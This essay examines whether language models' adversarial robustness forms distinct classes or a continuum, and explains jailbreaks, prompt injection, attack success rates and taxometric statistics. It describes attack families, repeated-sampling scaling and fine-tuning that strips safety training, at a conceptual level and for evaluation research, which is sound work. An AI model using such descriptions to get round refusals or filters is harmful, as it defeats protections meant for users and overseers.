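# Is the adversarial robustness of language models a category or a continuum?

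## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

The adversarial robustness of a language model is how well the model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail. In conversation, people tend to call models "robust" or "brittle", which suggests a difference in kind, but published test results usually give robustness as a percentage, which suggests a difference in degree. In *Taxometric Analysis*, the psychologists Ruscio and Wang (2022) illustrate the contrast with dogs and cats, which differ in kind, and tall and short people, who differ in degree.

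Suppose a laboratory gives two models the same harmful requests, wrapped in the same attacks. Model A gives a harmful answer to 4% of them and Model B to 40%. Model B did worse, but we can't tell from these two scores what sort of difference this is. Perhaps A has some protection that B lacks altogether, and other models, once tested, will resemble one or the other. Or perhaps the next dozen models will score 7%, 12%, 19%, 31% and so on, and A and B will look like two points along a range.

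The question matters most to people who have to set a cut-off. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains the same problem for treatment decisions in clinical psychology. If a condition is a continuum, the threshold for treatment has to come from criteria outside the diagnosis. If there are two groups, researchers can look for the cut-off that separates them. Similarly, if language models fall into two groups, a regulator's pass mark of 10% would be a discovery. On a continuum it would be a policy choice, which the regulator could defend only by pointing to something else, such as the damage that a given failure rate would do. A buyer facing two kinds of model mainly needs to know which kind is on offer, while a buyer facing a continuum has to decide how much robustness is worth paying for. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons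 Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, discuss what a benchmark must disclose to support procurement, release decisions or reports to regulators.

### Refusals, and ways around them

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, then train it further to behave like an assistant. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes the two usual techniques for this further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this further training that aims to curb harmful output. Its most visible result is the refusal, a reply in which the model declines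 a request.

A model that refuses a request may still be able to help with it. NIST points out that attackers can try to recover harmful capabilities that refusal training has suppressed but not removed. Developers therefore often add protection outside the model. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, describes filters that check a released model's inputs and outputs. A test may cover the model alone or the model with its filters, and the results can differ even though the product name is the same.

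A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what it would normally refuse. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the person using the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or other source that the model will later read while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that contains text meant to divert the assistant to another task. Such attacks are possible because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, with no reliable mark to tell them apart. Jailbreaks and injections both test adversarial robustness, but the attacker, the victim and the harm can all differ, so a model that withstands one may not withstand the other.

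### How responses become a success rate

A jailbreak benchmark starts from a fixed list of harmful requests, such as one for a letter that falsely accuses someone to their employer. Maple and colleagues call the original wording the seed prompt and the version altered by an attack the attack prompt. Families of attacks include setting the request inside a role-play, encoding it or translating it into a less common language, and using a program to search for a wording that works. The model under test answers the attack prompt, and a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether the answer counts as a failure.

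Judges differ a good deal in what they look at. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran three side by side in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The first was a list of refusal phrases, which counted any response containing none of them as a successful attack. The second was a classifier trained on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third was a language model following written instructions, which checked for refusal and then rated how specific and convincing the answer was. The phrase list would count a rambling, unhelpful reply that never refuses as a successful attack, while the language model should score it near zero. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which definition of failure was used.

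The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful under a stated procedure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the name is misleading, because it sounds like a share of attacks when researchers usually compute a share of attack goals, each goal being one harmful request. The two shares can differ when the attacker may try a request more than once. The number of tries allowed for each request is the attempt budget. If 50 requests with a budget of ten produce 500 responses, and 20 of those are harmful, each to a different request, the success rate is 4% counted by attempts. Counted by requests, where one harmful response is enough for the request to count as a success, it is 40%. These are the figures given above for Models A and B, but here both describe the same test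 of one model.

So the rate depends on more than the model. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as the joint product of the judge, the attack's settings and the model's settings, including how much randomness its operator allows in its answers. Even with all of these fixed, a low rate can have an uninteresting cause, since, as Maple and colleagues remark, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Their benchmark also sends each seed prompt unaltered, to separate the harm a model does under plain questioning from the harm the attack adds. Adversarial robustness concerns the added harm, and a model can answer harmful questions rather freely when simply asked yet get hardly any worse under attack.

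### What the tests observe and what they are meant to reveal

Saying that one model scored 4% and another 40% describes a test run. Calling the first model robust means inferring that it has a property that would show up in other tests as well, and nobody observes that property directly. Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem when they infer intelligence or depression from answers and behaviour, and they call the unseen property latent. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* describes the usual assumption behind the mathematics, which is that the latent property is a common cause of the things one can observe and that the link between them is probabilistic.

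A latent trait is an unobserved property that varies by degree, while a latent class is an unobserved group that a case either belongs to or does not. Both are inferred from many observed responses.

Height varies along a continuum, while blood group divides people into categories. A researcher without a tape measure could estimate people's heights from their shoe, glove and sleeve sizes. Each size is an indicator, an observed measure used to infer something that isn't measured directly. The indicators are inexact, but they rise and fall together because they all track height, which can take any value in its range. The researcher could call people "tall" above 175 centimetres or above 180, but either cutoff would be arbitrary. A laboratory infers blood group from whether a drop of blood clumps when it meets certain reagents, and the reactions sort people into groups that existed before the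 test. If a technician misreads a sample, the result may look doubtful, but the person still belongs to one group. The question needs statistics largely because uncertainty about where a case belongs can look the same in the data as a true position in the middle.

In psychiatry, the right comparison is often unclear. Ruscio and Wang give the example of depression: depressed people may form a separate group, or everyone may lie somewhere on a single spectrum. The format of a symptom questionnaire cannot settle this. Its individual questions are items, the smallest units that receive a score, and its scales, which add up several items, can serve as indicators. A clinic may use the total as a measure of severity or convert it into a yes-or-no diagnosis, and it can continue either practice whatever the evidence shows about the structure of depression.

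Psychiatry also produced a statistical test for whether something is a category or a continuum. In the 1960s the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl suspected that a person either had or did not have schizotypy, a proposed underlying liability to schizophrenia. He and his colleagues developed a method for testing such conjectures and circulated it in technical reports. In *Bootstraps taxometrics* (1995), Meehl insisted that whether a structure consists of categories or dimensions is an empirical question and "not a matter of convention or preference".

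The case, which in psychiatry is a patient, is here a language model. An item is a single test prompt, scored pass or fail. One indicator might be a model's success rate against role-play attacks, and another its success rate against encoding attacks. The latent property is adversarial robustness, if the indicators turn out to share one. Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016), in *Kinds versus continua*, reviewed the statistical models available to psychiatry and concluded that the category and continuum hypotheses can both be true and are not the only possibilities. Language models could fall into two groups and still vary by degree within each.

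### One response, one model, all models

Much of the confusion about "robust" and "brittle" comes from mixing up questions about a response, a model and the population of models.

A judge decides whether a given response is safe or unsafe. The verdict usually has two values, which may be one reason people feel that robustness must have two values as well. Maple and colleagues observe, however, that responses do not divide cleanly into refusals and compliance. A reply can open with a warning and go on to supply usable detail, or sound cooperative and contain nothing of use. Their judges therefore score separately whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps anyone carry it out. Fixed rules then turn these scores into a violation or a non-violation, so the line between the two is one the assessors have drawn. Even if responses did fall naturally into two kinds,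 the robustness of models could still be a matter of degree, just as a coin that lands only heads or tails can have any probability of landing heads.

Red teaming, in which people or programs probe a system for failures, tests whether a particular model is breakable. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such work often serves as an "existence proof". One harmful response is enough to show that the model can fail, which may be all a developer looking for faults needs to know. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that these testers did not succeed. NIST warns that evaluations may understate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

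Even if every model breaks under enough pressure, robustness could still be either a category or a continuum, because being breakable would not distinguish one model from another. Some models might break within ten tries and the others only after a million, with none in between. It is equally possible that models break at every intermediate number of tries.

Whether adversarial robustness is a category or a continuum is a question about the population of models, so comparing two models cannot settle it, however far apart their scores are. A grading scheme cannot settle it either. Ruscio (2015) points out that a court or clinic can sort people into psychopaths and nonpsychopaths whatever the latent structure of psychopathy is, because sorting requires only a rule. A certifier could likewise label models "robust" or "not robust", but the labels would not be evidence that the groups existed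 beforehand. Ruscio also distinguishes the structure of a property from the structure that appears in a particular data set. A table of five old, lightly trained models and five recent, heavily protected ones would probably show two clusters because of how the models were selected.

A proper answer needs many models, several indicators for each, and a method that can support either answer. Meehl's taxometric procedures are one such method. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a means of investigating whether differences between individuals are latently dimensional or categorical. They test for patterns that a hidden division would produce in the relations among the indicators, so it matters what could cause such a division among models.

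## What would make robust and brittle models two real classes

A taxon is a latent class that exists in a population whether or not anyone sets a cutoff, and the cases outside it are its complement. If robust models are a taxon, they share something that other models lack, and it affected their results on many different tests before any certifier set a pass mark. A taxon also has a definite base rate, the share of cases that belong to it. Meehl treated the base rate as a quantity that researchers estimate from data, so an estimate can be wrong.

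Classes created by a cut-off on a continuum have no base rate in this sense. Suppose 40 models have attack success rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, up to 40%. Ten of them count as robust with a cut-off at 10%, and twenty with a cut-off at 20%. Someone may have good reasons to prefer the stricter cut-off, but they haven't discovered anything about the models that other people missed.

A distribution of scores is two-peaked when a plot of many models' results has two peaks with a dip between them. Two peaks and two classes can each occur without the other, although people often take two peaks as proof of two classes.

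Models could form two taxa even if none were unbreakable, so an absolute divide between breakable and unbreakable models would be a stronger claim. A model is unbreakable if no input an attacker could send gives it any chance of producing a harmful response. Probably no unfiltered language model meets this standard, because a language model assigns every possible next token a probability above zero. Unless its operator cuts off the unlikely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing.

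The members of a taxon don't have to be alike either, so differences among robust models would not refute the idea of two classes. For example, attacks could succeed 1% to 8% of the time against robust models and 25% to 90% of the time against brittle ones. The review by Borsboom and colleagues also covers statistical models in which a case belongs partly to several classes, and others in which the same construct is continuous for some individuals and categorical for others. Evidence against two classes would therefore not establish a simple scale.

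### Two peaks and two classes

Statistics textbooks used to give the heights of men and women as their standard example of a two-peaked distribution. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) checked the example against a US survey of people in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2.92, and the women averaged 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75. Schilling and colleagues combined two normal distributions, or bell curves, with these values and got one broad hump. The population contains two groups that a plot of its heights doesn't show. This is a simple case of Ruscio's distinction between the structure of a property and the structure of a data set.

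The general result concerns an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, σ. If their means are μ₁ and μ₂, the mixture has two peaks only when

|μ₂ − μ₁| > 2σ

The proof uses the shape of a bell curve, which bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards, like a bowl, further out. If the two means are more than 2σ apart, the point halfway between them is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a dip. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards at the halfway point, and their sum has its single peak there.

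Suppose language models fall into two equally large groups, with average success rates of 20% and 34% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in each. A plot of all the models would have one peak, because the means are 14 points apart and two peaks require a separation of more than 16. (Bell curves are only an approximation here, since success rates can't go below 0%.) Unequal groups have to be further apart. If only 30% of models are in the robust group, the required separation is about 2.7 standard deviations, or 22 points, according to the factors that Schilling and colleagues calculated. Just above the required separation, the dip between the peaks is slight. For a conspicuous dip, with the middle about a third lower than the peaks, two equal groups have to be about three standard deviations apart.

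It is just as easy to see two classes where there is only one. A photograph published in 1914 shows 175 students of a Connecticut college, all men, lined up by height, with two clear peaks. Because the students had been measured properly, without shoes, Schilling and colleagues attributed the second peak to chance. They also describe an older exercise in which a researcher drew 12 samples of 50 from a single normal distribution, and about eight of the histograms were irregular enough to pass for two-peaked. Two peaks in the scores of 50 models on a benchmark could likewise be due to chance.

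Scores can also form two genuine peaks without there being two separate kinds of model. If half of all developers spend a little on safety training and the other half spend a lot, scores will bunch in two places however many models one tests. The middle would fill up as soon as some developers spent a moderate amount. Whether such groups count as taxa is debatable, since they do exist in the current population, but they would be a poor basis for a lasting standard.

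Combining several indicators can help reveal hidden classes. Suppose four families of attack each separate two groups of models by 1.5 standard deviations, and none of the four scores has two peaks on its own. If the scores are otherwise unrelated within each group, their average has half the spread within each group, so the groups are three standard deviations apart on the average. Meehl's circle tested its early methods on a known division. The list of his papers in the University of Minnesota's *Taxometrics using Coherent Cut Kinetics* (2014) includes several reports on whether the methods could recover people's sex from their answers to a personality questionnaire.

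### Hard cases for the definitions

A base model, which has gone through only the first stage of training and no safety training, seems the obvious candidate for a brittle class. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) compared the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with its safety-tuned version by sending each harmful request many times with random distortions. Biroli treats each attempt as a jump over a barrier of height E, with an e^(−E) chance of a harmful response. The average barrier was 0.72 for the base model and 4.40 for the tuned one, which correspond to typical chances of about 49% and 1.2% per attempt.

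That fortyfold difference is weaker evidence for separate classes than it seems. Biroli chose the strength of the distortion separately for each model, aiming for a success rate between 1% and 5%, and this partly explains why the four tuned models in the study look similar. An automated judge decided which responses were unsafe, and when people checked its verdicts on a smaller Qwen model, they agreed with only 14% of those it had flagged.

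Still, it would not be surprising if a mixed population of base and tuned models contained a taxon caused by safety training. That finding would be of little use to a buyer choosing among tuned models. The question also fits base models poorly, because they have been given no intended behaviour to keep to and have not learned the refusals that a jailbreak is meant to get around.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) used further fine-tuning to undo the safety training of 22 models, which made them willing to act as attackers. If safety-tuned models are a taxon, each of the 22 left it. The taxon could still be real, since things can change kind, as water does when it freezes. An experimenter could look for intermediate states by stopping the fine-tuning at various points and testing the partly converted models. If resistance to every family of attack held up for a while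 and then collapsed all at once, that would look like a change of kind, whereas if it declined gradually, the original and the fully fine-tuned model would be the ends of a range. Either result would describe the path of only one model, and the population contains intermediate models only if people make and keep them.

The same weights can be robust with an external filter and brittle without one, so the case being classified has to be the whole system that a user reaches, including the filter. A filter is either present or absent, but its effect can be of any size, so adding one doesn't necessarily divide systems into two classes. If attacks on a model succeed 30% of the time, a filter that catches 90% of its harmful responses lowers the rate to 3%, while one that catches 20% lowers it to 24%. Many filters also have an adjustable threshold, so an operator can choose a point in between.

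The last case is a test that already sorts models into robust and brittle. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) examines how well nine models stay accurate under pressure. Each model receives a text about a concept such as natural selection, cut short by varying amounts, and then answers increasingly specific questions. In the fourth turn, the questioner mentions an invented expert or claim to see whether the model accepts it. This isn't a jailbreak test, because the questioner doesn't seek answers the model would refuse to give. Three language models grade the answers, and a formula combines the grades into a continuous score. Models that score above 0.60 are "robust", those above 0.30 and up to 0.60 are "competent", and the rest are "brittle". Baxi calls these groups phenotypes, a word from biology that suggests natural types.

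The classes here are defined by cut-offs on a score. The study doesn't test whether the groups exist apart from these cut-offs, and the widest gap in the scores, between 0.911 and 0.752, falls inside the robust group. Six of the nine printed labels also don't match the stated cut-offs. GPT-5, for example, scores 0.534 and is labelled "brittle", though the cut-offs would make it "competent". All nine labels match if the scores are first rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and Baxi mentions normalising scores across the models tested.

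If that is how the labels came about, the worst model in any batch is automatically brittle and the best is robust. Had the batch included a tenth model with a score of 0.20, GPT-5's stretched score would have risen from 0.15 to 0.47, and its label would have changed to "competent" even though its answers were the same. Membership in a taxon can't change this way, because it doesn't depend on which other cases a researcher tested.

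### The causal argument for classes

One reason to expect real classes is that some causes of robustness seem to work like switches. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some causes of robustness are either present or absent. A developer did or did not give a model safety training, and did or did not put a filter around it.
2. Such a cause affects a model's results against many families of attack at once.
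3. Apart from this cause, little else makes the results against different families rise and fall together.
4. Models that have the cause therefore form a taxon, and measurements of several families of attack should reveal it.

Psychologists make the same kind of argument about a single gene with a large effect. It also applies to sex in the height example. Other causes blur the effect of sex on any single measurement, such as height, but sex shifts enough measurements together that we can recover the two groups from the data.

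Robustness can look like a continuum even if each of its causes is either present or absent. Suppose there are ten safeguards, and each is present in half of all models, independently of the others. About two thirds of the models will then have four, five or six safeguards, and only about one in a thousand will have all ten. If each safeguard contributes a similar amount, most models will be moderately robust, and they won't split into two classes.

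A defender of classes can reply that safeguards are not independent. A company that pays for safety training probably also pays for filters and testing, while someone who releases a hobby project may do none of these. If safeguards come as a package, they act together as one large cause that is either present or absent. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about how companies behave. Oddly, the taxon would then consist of the products of careful companies, and it could disappear once cheap safeguards became available separately.

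Haslam (2009), in *The taxon concept is not taxonic*, raises a more basic difficulty. The psychologist William Grove had proposed that latent variables are either taxonic or not, with nothing in between. Haslam answers that some accepted causes of taxa don't produce clear-cut outcomes, and that some data contain cases with intermediate membership. If so, being taxonic is itself a matter of degree. Haslam concludes that one should be wary of drawing strong conclusions about causes from calling something a taxon, but not that the label is arbitrary.

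Safety training gives researchers a reason to look for two classes of language model, but its existence doesn't show that there are two. Even if researchers found two classes, that wouldn't show that safety training had produced them. Safety training may also vary too much to be treated as simply present or absent, because developers decide how many examples to use, how long to train and which attacks to include.

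### The argument for a gradient

The rival argument starts from causes that come in amounts:

1. The amount of safety training, the skill of the attacker and the number of samples all vary by degree.
2. The attack success rate changes smoothly as each of them changes.
3. Models in use differ in these respects by many different amounts, with no large gap.
4. Models therefore differ in robustness by degree.

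There is a fair amount of evidence that success changes smoothly. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports on more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. The attackers were language models that imitated human red teamers. More capable models made better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The study models this with an equation in which p is the success rate:

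log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

The left side is the log-odds of success, so the relation is a straight line in log-odds and an S-shaped curve in percentages. For example, if a is 0 and b is 1, an attacker two units less capable than the target succeeds 12% of the time. The success rate is 27% at one unit less, 50% at equality, 73% at one unit more and 88% at two units more. The curve is continuous throughout, although its steep middle could look like a boundary.

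Work on computing power supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compared four types of attack by the amount of computation each used, and described their success with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines computation used for defence, in models that reason before they answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate of an attack of fixed strength tended towards zero as the model did more reasoning. In some tests, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful before further reasoning made it less so.

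Most of this evidence, however, concerns the attacker or the test conditions, not differences between models. Attack success could rise smoothly with the attacker's skill for every model, and the models could still fall into two classes, each with its own kind of curve. Similarly, the risk of illness rises smoothly with the dose of a virus in both vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but the two groups have different curves.

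The best reply is that the capability-gap equation also includes the target's capability. If that capability largely predicts how often attacks on the target succeed, and capability varies by degree, then at least part of the difference between models is gradual. I think this reply only partly succeeds.

Four early Llama models did not follow the common pattern, so something besides capability affects how well a target resists attack. They might belong to a separate class, or they might have had an unusual amount of safety training, and four models from one developer aren't enough to tell which. Fitting a smooth function produces a smooth curve even if the models fall into two classes, so a researcher would notice a division only by looking at the models that fit badly.

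Another objection is that gradual causes can have sudden effects. Water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature. A model's resistance might likewise drop suddenly at some level of adversarial pressure, and models on opposite sides of that transition could then differ in kind. Work from Harvard University on repeated sampling describes what looks like such a transition.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

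Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied how the chance of at least one harmful response grows with the number of samples, k. It is easier to follow the share of requests that have produced no harmful response so far. With no attack, or a weak one, this share shrinks roughly as

C × k^(−ν)

where C and ν are constants. This is the polynomial regime. When a strong adversarial text accompanies the request, the share shrinks much faster, roughly as

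C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

which is the exponential regime. For illustration, let C be 1 and ν be 0.5. In the polynomial regime 10% of requests are still unbroken after 100 samples, and 5% after 400. With μ at 0.01, the figures are 3.7% and 0.09%.

The difference comes from the safest requests. If a single response to a request is safe with probability p, then k responses are all safe with probability p^k. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to 1, their responses usually stay safe over many samples, so the share of requests with only safe responses shrinks slowly. If even the safest request has a p of only 0.99, each further sample removes at least 1% of the remaining share, and the decline is exponential.

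Halder and colleagues found that GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to the polynomial pattern under attack, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed from it. The regime depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training, so the polynomial and exponential regimes are not two classes of model. The same Llama model can be in the polynomial regime without an attack and in the exponential regime with one, and a stronger attack might move GPT-Turbo-4.5 into the exponential regime too.

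The mathematics also puts no gap between the regimes, because the constant μ can be zero or any positive number. Zero is special in theory, but a model with a μ of 0.0001 would look just like one with a μ of zero until someone had drawn several thousand samples. Neither regime makes a model unbreakable, because the share of unbroken requests falls towards zero in both as more samples are drawn.

Biroli doubts that the exponential regime reflects the model at all, because any benchmark has a limited number of requests. After enough attempts, only the hardest request remains unbroken, and the chance that a single request survives always declines exponentially. In Biroli's data, exponential decline began later with larger sets of requests, as this explanation predicts. However, the experiments used random distortions, and Biroli's theory does not cover attacks that improve their wording step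 by step, so it may not account for everything in the Harvard results.

If many models were tested under the same attack and their curves formed distinct clusters, that would be evidence for classes. Biroli's five models all follow one family of curves, which differ in the average height of the barrier and in how much the barrier varies between requests. The variation falls into two groups, about 1.8 for the tuned Qwen2.5-7B and for Llama-3.1-8B, and between 0.3 and 0.7 for the other three. With only five models, this split may not be real. It also doesn't separate brittle models from robust ones, because the group with less variation includes both the base model, which is by far the easiest to break, and Google's safety-tuned Gemma.

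## How taxometric procedures test for a class

A plot of scores can't reliably reveal classes, so Meehl studied how several indicators relate to each other. If a class exists and two indicators each separate its members from everyone else, the indicators will correlate most strongly where members and non-members are mixed. They will correlate weakly or not at all among members alone or non-members alone.

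Ruscio illustrates the idea with men and women, using height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues. Among women alone or men alone, knowing how high someone's voice is hardly helps predict how well they read faces and gestures. It does help in a mixed group, because a high voice suggests a woman, and women are better on average at reading such cues. A researcher who doesn't know anyone's sex can use height to vary the mixture, since very short adults are nearly all women, very tall adults are nearly all men, and those in between are some of each. The association between pitch and sensitivity is therefore weak among the shortest and tallest adults and strongest among those of middle height.

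### The covariance formula

Meehl called this procedure MAXCOV, for maximum covariance. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and it equals their correlation when both have a standard deviation of 1. MAXCOV needs at least three indicators. The researcher sorts the cases by one of them, the input, and divides them into windows of cases with similar scores. The researcher then calculates the covariance of the other two indicators, the outputs, within each window.

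Let p be the share of a window's cases that belong to the taxon. If the complement averages zero on both outputs, the taxon's averages are simply the mean differences between the groups, d₁ and d₂. Let t be the covariance of the outputs among taxon members, and c their covariance in the complement. The covariance in the whole window is the average product of the two outputs minus the product of their averages:

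1. The average product is d₁d₂ + t among taxon members and c in the complement, so in the window it is p(d₁d₂ + t) + (1 − p)c.
2. The two outputs average pd₁ and pd₂ in the window, and the product of these averages is p²d₁d₂.
3. Subtracting gives the formula.

covariance = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ + p × t + (1 − p) × c

If the two groups' means differ by 2 on both outputs and the outputs are unrelated within each group, the covariance in a window is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of the window's cases that belong to the taxon. The covariance is 0.36 when p is 0.1, rises to 1.0 when p is 0.5, and falls back to 0.36 when p is 0.9. It is zero when the window contains only one group.

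The US survey heights that Schilling and colleagues used show how a sorting variable changes p. The table assumes equal numbers of men and women, who differ on average by 2 on each of two other measures. Within each sex, those two measures are unrelated.

| Height in inches | Share of men | Covariance of the other two measures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 64 | 15% | 0.52 |
| 66.7 | 50% | 1.00 |
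| 69 | 82% | 0.59 |
| 72 | 97% | 0.10 |

The plot of these people's heights has a single hump, but the covariances have a clear peak.

On a continuum, indicators are correlated because they all reflect the same trait. Suppose each indicator is the sum of the trait and its own random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Cases with the same input score still differ in the trait, because the input contains error, and these differences make the outputs covary. The variance of the trait among cases with the same input score is 0.5, whatever that score is, so the covariance of the outputs is 0.5 in every window and the curve is flat.

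A correlation across the whole sample can't distinguish these two structures. Any two indicators correlate at 0.5 both in the continuum example and when there are two groups of equal size whose means differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The difference appears only when the researcher compares one window with the next.

A MAXCOV curve also gives an estimate of the taxon's size. If the peak is 1.0, a window with a covariance of 0.36 must have a taxon share of either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which side of the peak it lies. Averaging these shares over all the cases gives the base rate. The researcher can repeat this with the indicators in different roles, which produces 12 curves if there are four indicators. If the class is real, the estimates should roughly agree. Meehl relied on this agreement instead of a single significance test.

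### Three other procedures

*Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* (Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2018) describes three more procedures that use other calculations to search for a class. Researchers usually run several procedures on the same data.

MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut") needs only two indicators, an input and an output. The researcher sorts the cases by their input scores, places a cut near the bottom, and subtracts the average output score of the cases below the cut from the average of those above it. The researcher then moves the cut up and repeats the calculation.

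Suppose 30 of 100 cases belong to a taxon, the input sorts them perfectly, and members average 2 points more on the output. A cut between the 70th and 71st cases gives a difference of 2.0 between the average outputs above and below it. A cut in the middle puts 20 non-members in the upper half, and the difference falls to 1.2. If only the top 15 cases are above the cut, the other 15 members raise the average below it, and the difference is 1.65. The curve therefore peaks at the boundary of the class. Real inputs sort cases less well, so the peaks are rounder in practice.

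A continuum gives a bowl-shaped MAMBAC curve. If both indicators are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, a cut in the middle gives a difference in means of 0.80. Cutting off the top tenth gives 0.97, and the top 2% gives 1.24, because the few cases above the cut are increasingly extreme. The difference also grows as the cut moves toward the bottom.

MAXEIG, for "maximum eigenvalue", extends MAXCOV to any number of outputs. In each window, the researcher arranges the covariances between every pair of outputs in a square table and calculates its largest eigenvalue, which summarises how strongly the outputs vary together. With two outputs, it equals the size of their covariance. With four outputs that all covary equally, it is three times their covariance. As with MAXCOV, a class should produce a peak and a continuum should produce a flat curve.

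MAXEIG windows usually overlap. James, Dubey and colleagues (2016), in *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, divided 1,139 people into 25 windows, with neighbouring windows sharing 90% of their members. Each window held about 335 people. Without the overlap, each would have held about 45, and the covariances calculated from them would have been rather noisy.

In L-Mode, short for "latent mode", the researcher combines all the indicators into one score for each case, without making a cut. The weights come from a factor analysis, which estimates a continuous dimension from the correlations among the indicators. A plot of the scores should have two peaks if there is a class and one if there is a continuum. Groups that overlap on every indicator can separate on the combined score, as in the earlier example with four families of attack.

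### Simulated comparison data and the CCFI

Real curves are seldom clearly peaked or clearly flat. For decades, researchers judged them by eye. Wang and Ruscio (2017) explain that this also held back research on the method itself, since experts had to inspect the output of every analysis in a simulation study. In 2007, Ruscio and two colleagues introduced a way to compare the observed curve with the curves these particular data would give if there were a class and if there were a continuum.

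*Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* (Kliem, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether adolescents with a gaming problem form a separate class. Kliem and colleagues generated two artificial populations of 100,000 cases each, one with two classes and one with a continuum. Both reproduced features of the real data, such as the skewness of the indicators and the correlations among them. They then drew 100 samples from each population, each the size of the real sample, and ran the same taxometric procedures on them.

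The comparison curve fit index, or CCFI, expresses which set of simulated curves the real curve resembles more. The researcher measures the distance between the real curve and the average simulated curve at each point, squares these distances, averages them and takes the square root. If F(dim) is the resulting distance from the dimensional curve and F(cat) the distance from the categorical one, then

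CCFI = F(dim) / (F(dim) + F(cat))

Suppose a real curve has heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 at four points. The simulated categorical curve has heights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and the dimensional one is flat at 0.5. The root-mean-square distance from the real curve is 0.07 for the categorical curve and 0.25 for the dimensional one, so the CCFI is 0.25 / (0.07 + 0.25), or 0.78. A CCFI of 1 means a perfect match with the categorical curve, 0 a perfect match with the dimensional one, and 0.5 an equally good match with both. The index isn't a probability, so 0.78 doesn't mean a 78% chance of a class.

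Researchers usually treat CCFI values between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous. James and colleagues used a wider zone, from 0.40 to 0.60, which Stamovlasis and colleagues describe as the conservative choice. Stamovlasis and colleagues also tried the procedures on artificial data whose structure they knew, and the average CCFI was 0.27 for a continuum and 0.90 for a class. In a much larger simulation study that Haslam and colleagues cite, the average CCFI from several procedures identified the right structure 99.4% of the time.

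To simulate a class, the researcher has to estimate its size, and a bad estimate can distort the comparison. *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses* (Ruscio, Carney and colleagues, 2017) proposed calculating a CCFI profile instead, which means repeating the analysis for 39 possible base rates, from 2.5% to 97.5%. If there is a class, the CCFI should be highest near its true size. Kliem and colleagues used this method on 36,630 German ninth-graders. The CCFI averaged 0.31 with the nine symptoms in the American diagnostic manual and 0.18 with the four in the international one. It stayed below 0.5 at every base rate, which pointed to a continuum under both sets of criteria.

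### What the data have to look like

Stamovlasis and colleagues list the usual requirements, and James and colleagues add one for the size of the class:

- **Sample size:** at least 300 cases.
- **Indicators:** at least two, each with four or more ordered values.
- **Separation:** the supposed groups should differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on every indicator.
- **Within-group correlation:** the indicators should correlate at no more than 0.30 within each group.
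- **Taxon share:** the class should make up at least 5% of the sample, and preferably 10%.

Two indicators are enough for MAMBAC but not for the other procedures. *Persistently ambiguous* (2026), a taxometric study of suicidal thoughts, gives three as the minimum. One of its two questionnaires had five items, but only three separated the extremes of the sample well enough to be kept.

The covariance formula shows why separation and within-group correlation matter. Mixing the groups adds the most covariance when p is 0.5, where it adds a quarter of d₁ × d₂. That is 1.0 if the groups are 2 standard deviations apart on both outputs, 0.39 if they are 1.25 apart, and 0.16 if they are 0.8 apart. A difference of 0.16 between windows could easily be noise. If the indicators correlate within the groups, the whole curve is higher and the peak stands out less.

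Taxon share matters because a peak requires windows where members and non-members are about equally common. If only 3% of cases belong to the class, even the top window may contain mostly non-members, and the curve will rise towards the right without falling again. A large sample helps. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Categories or dimensions?* that the number of class members matters more than their share, so 3% of 10,000 cases may be enough even though 3% of 300, which is nine cases, is not.

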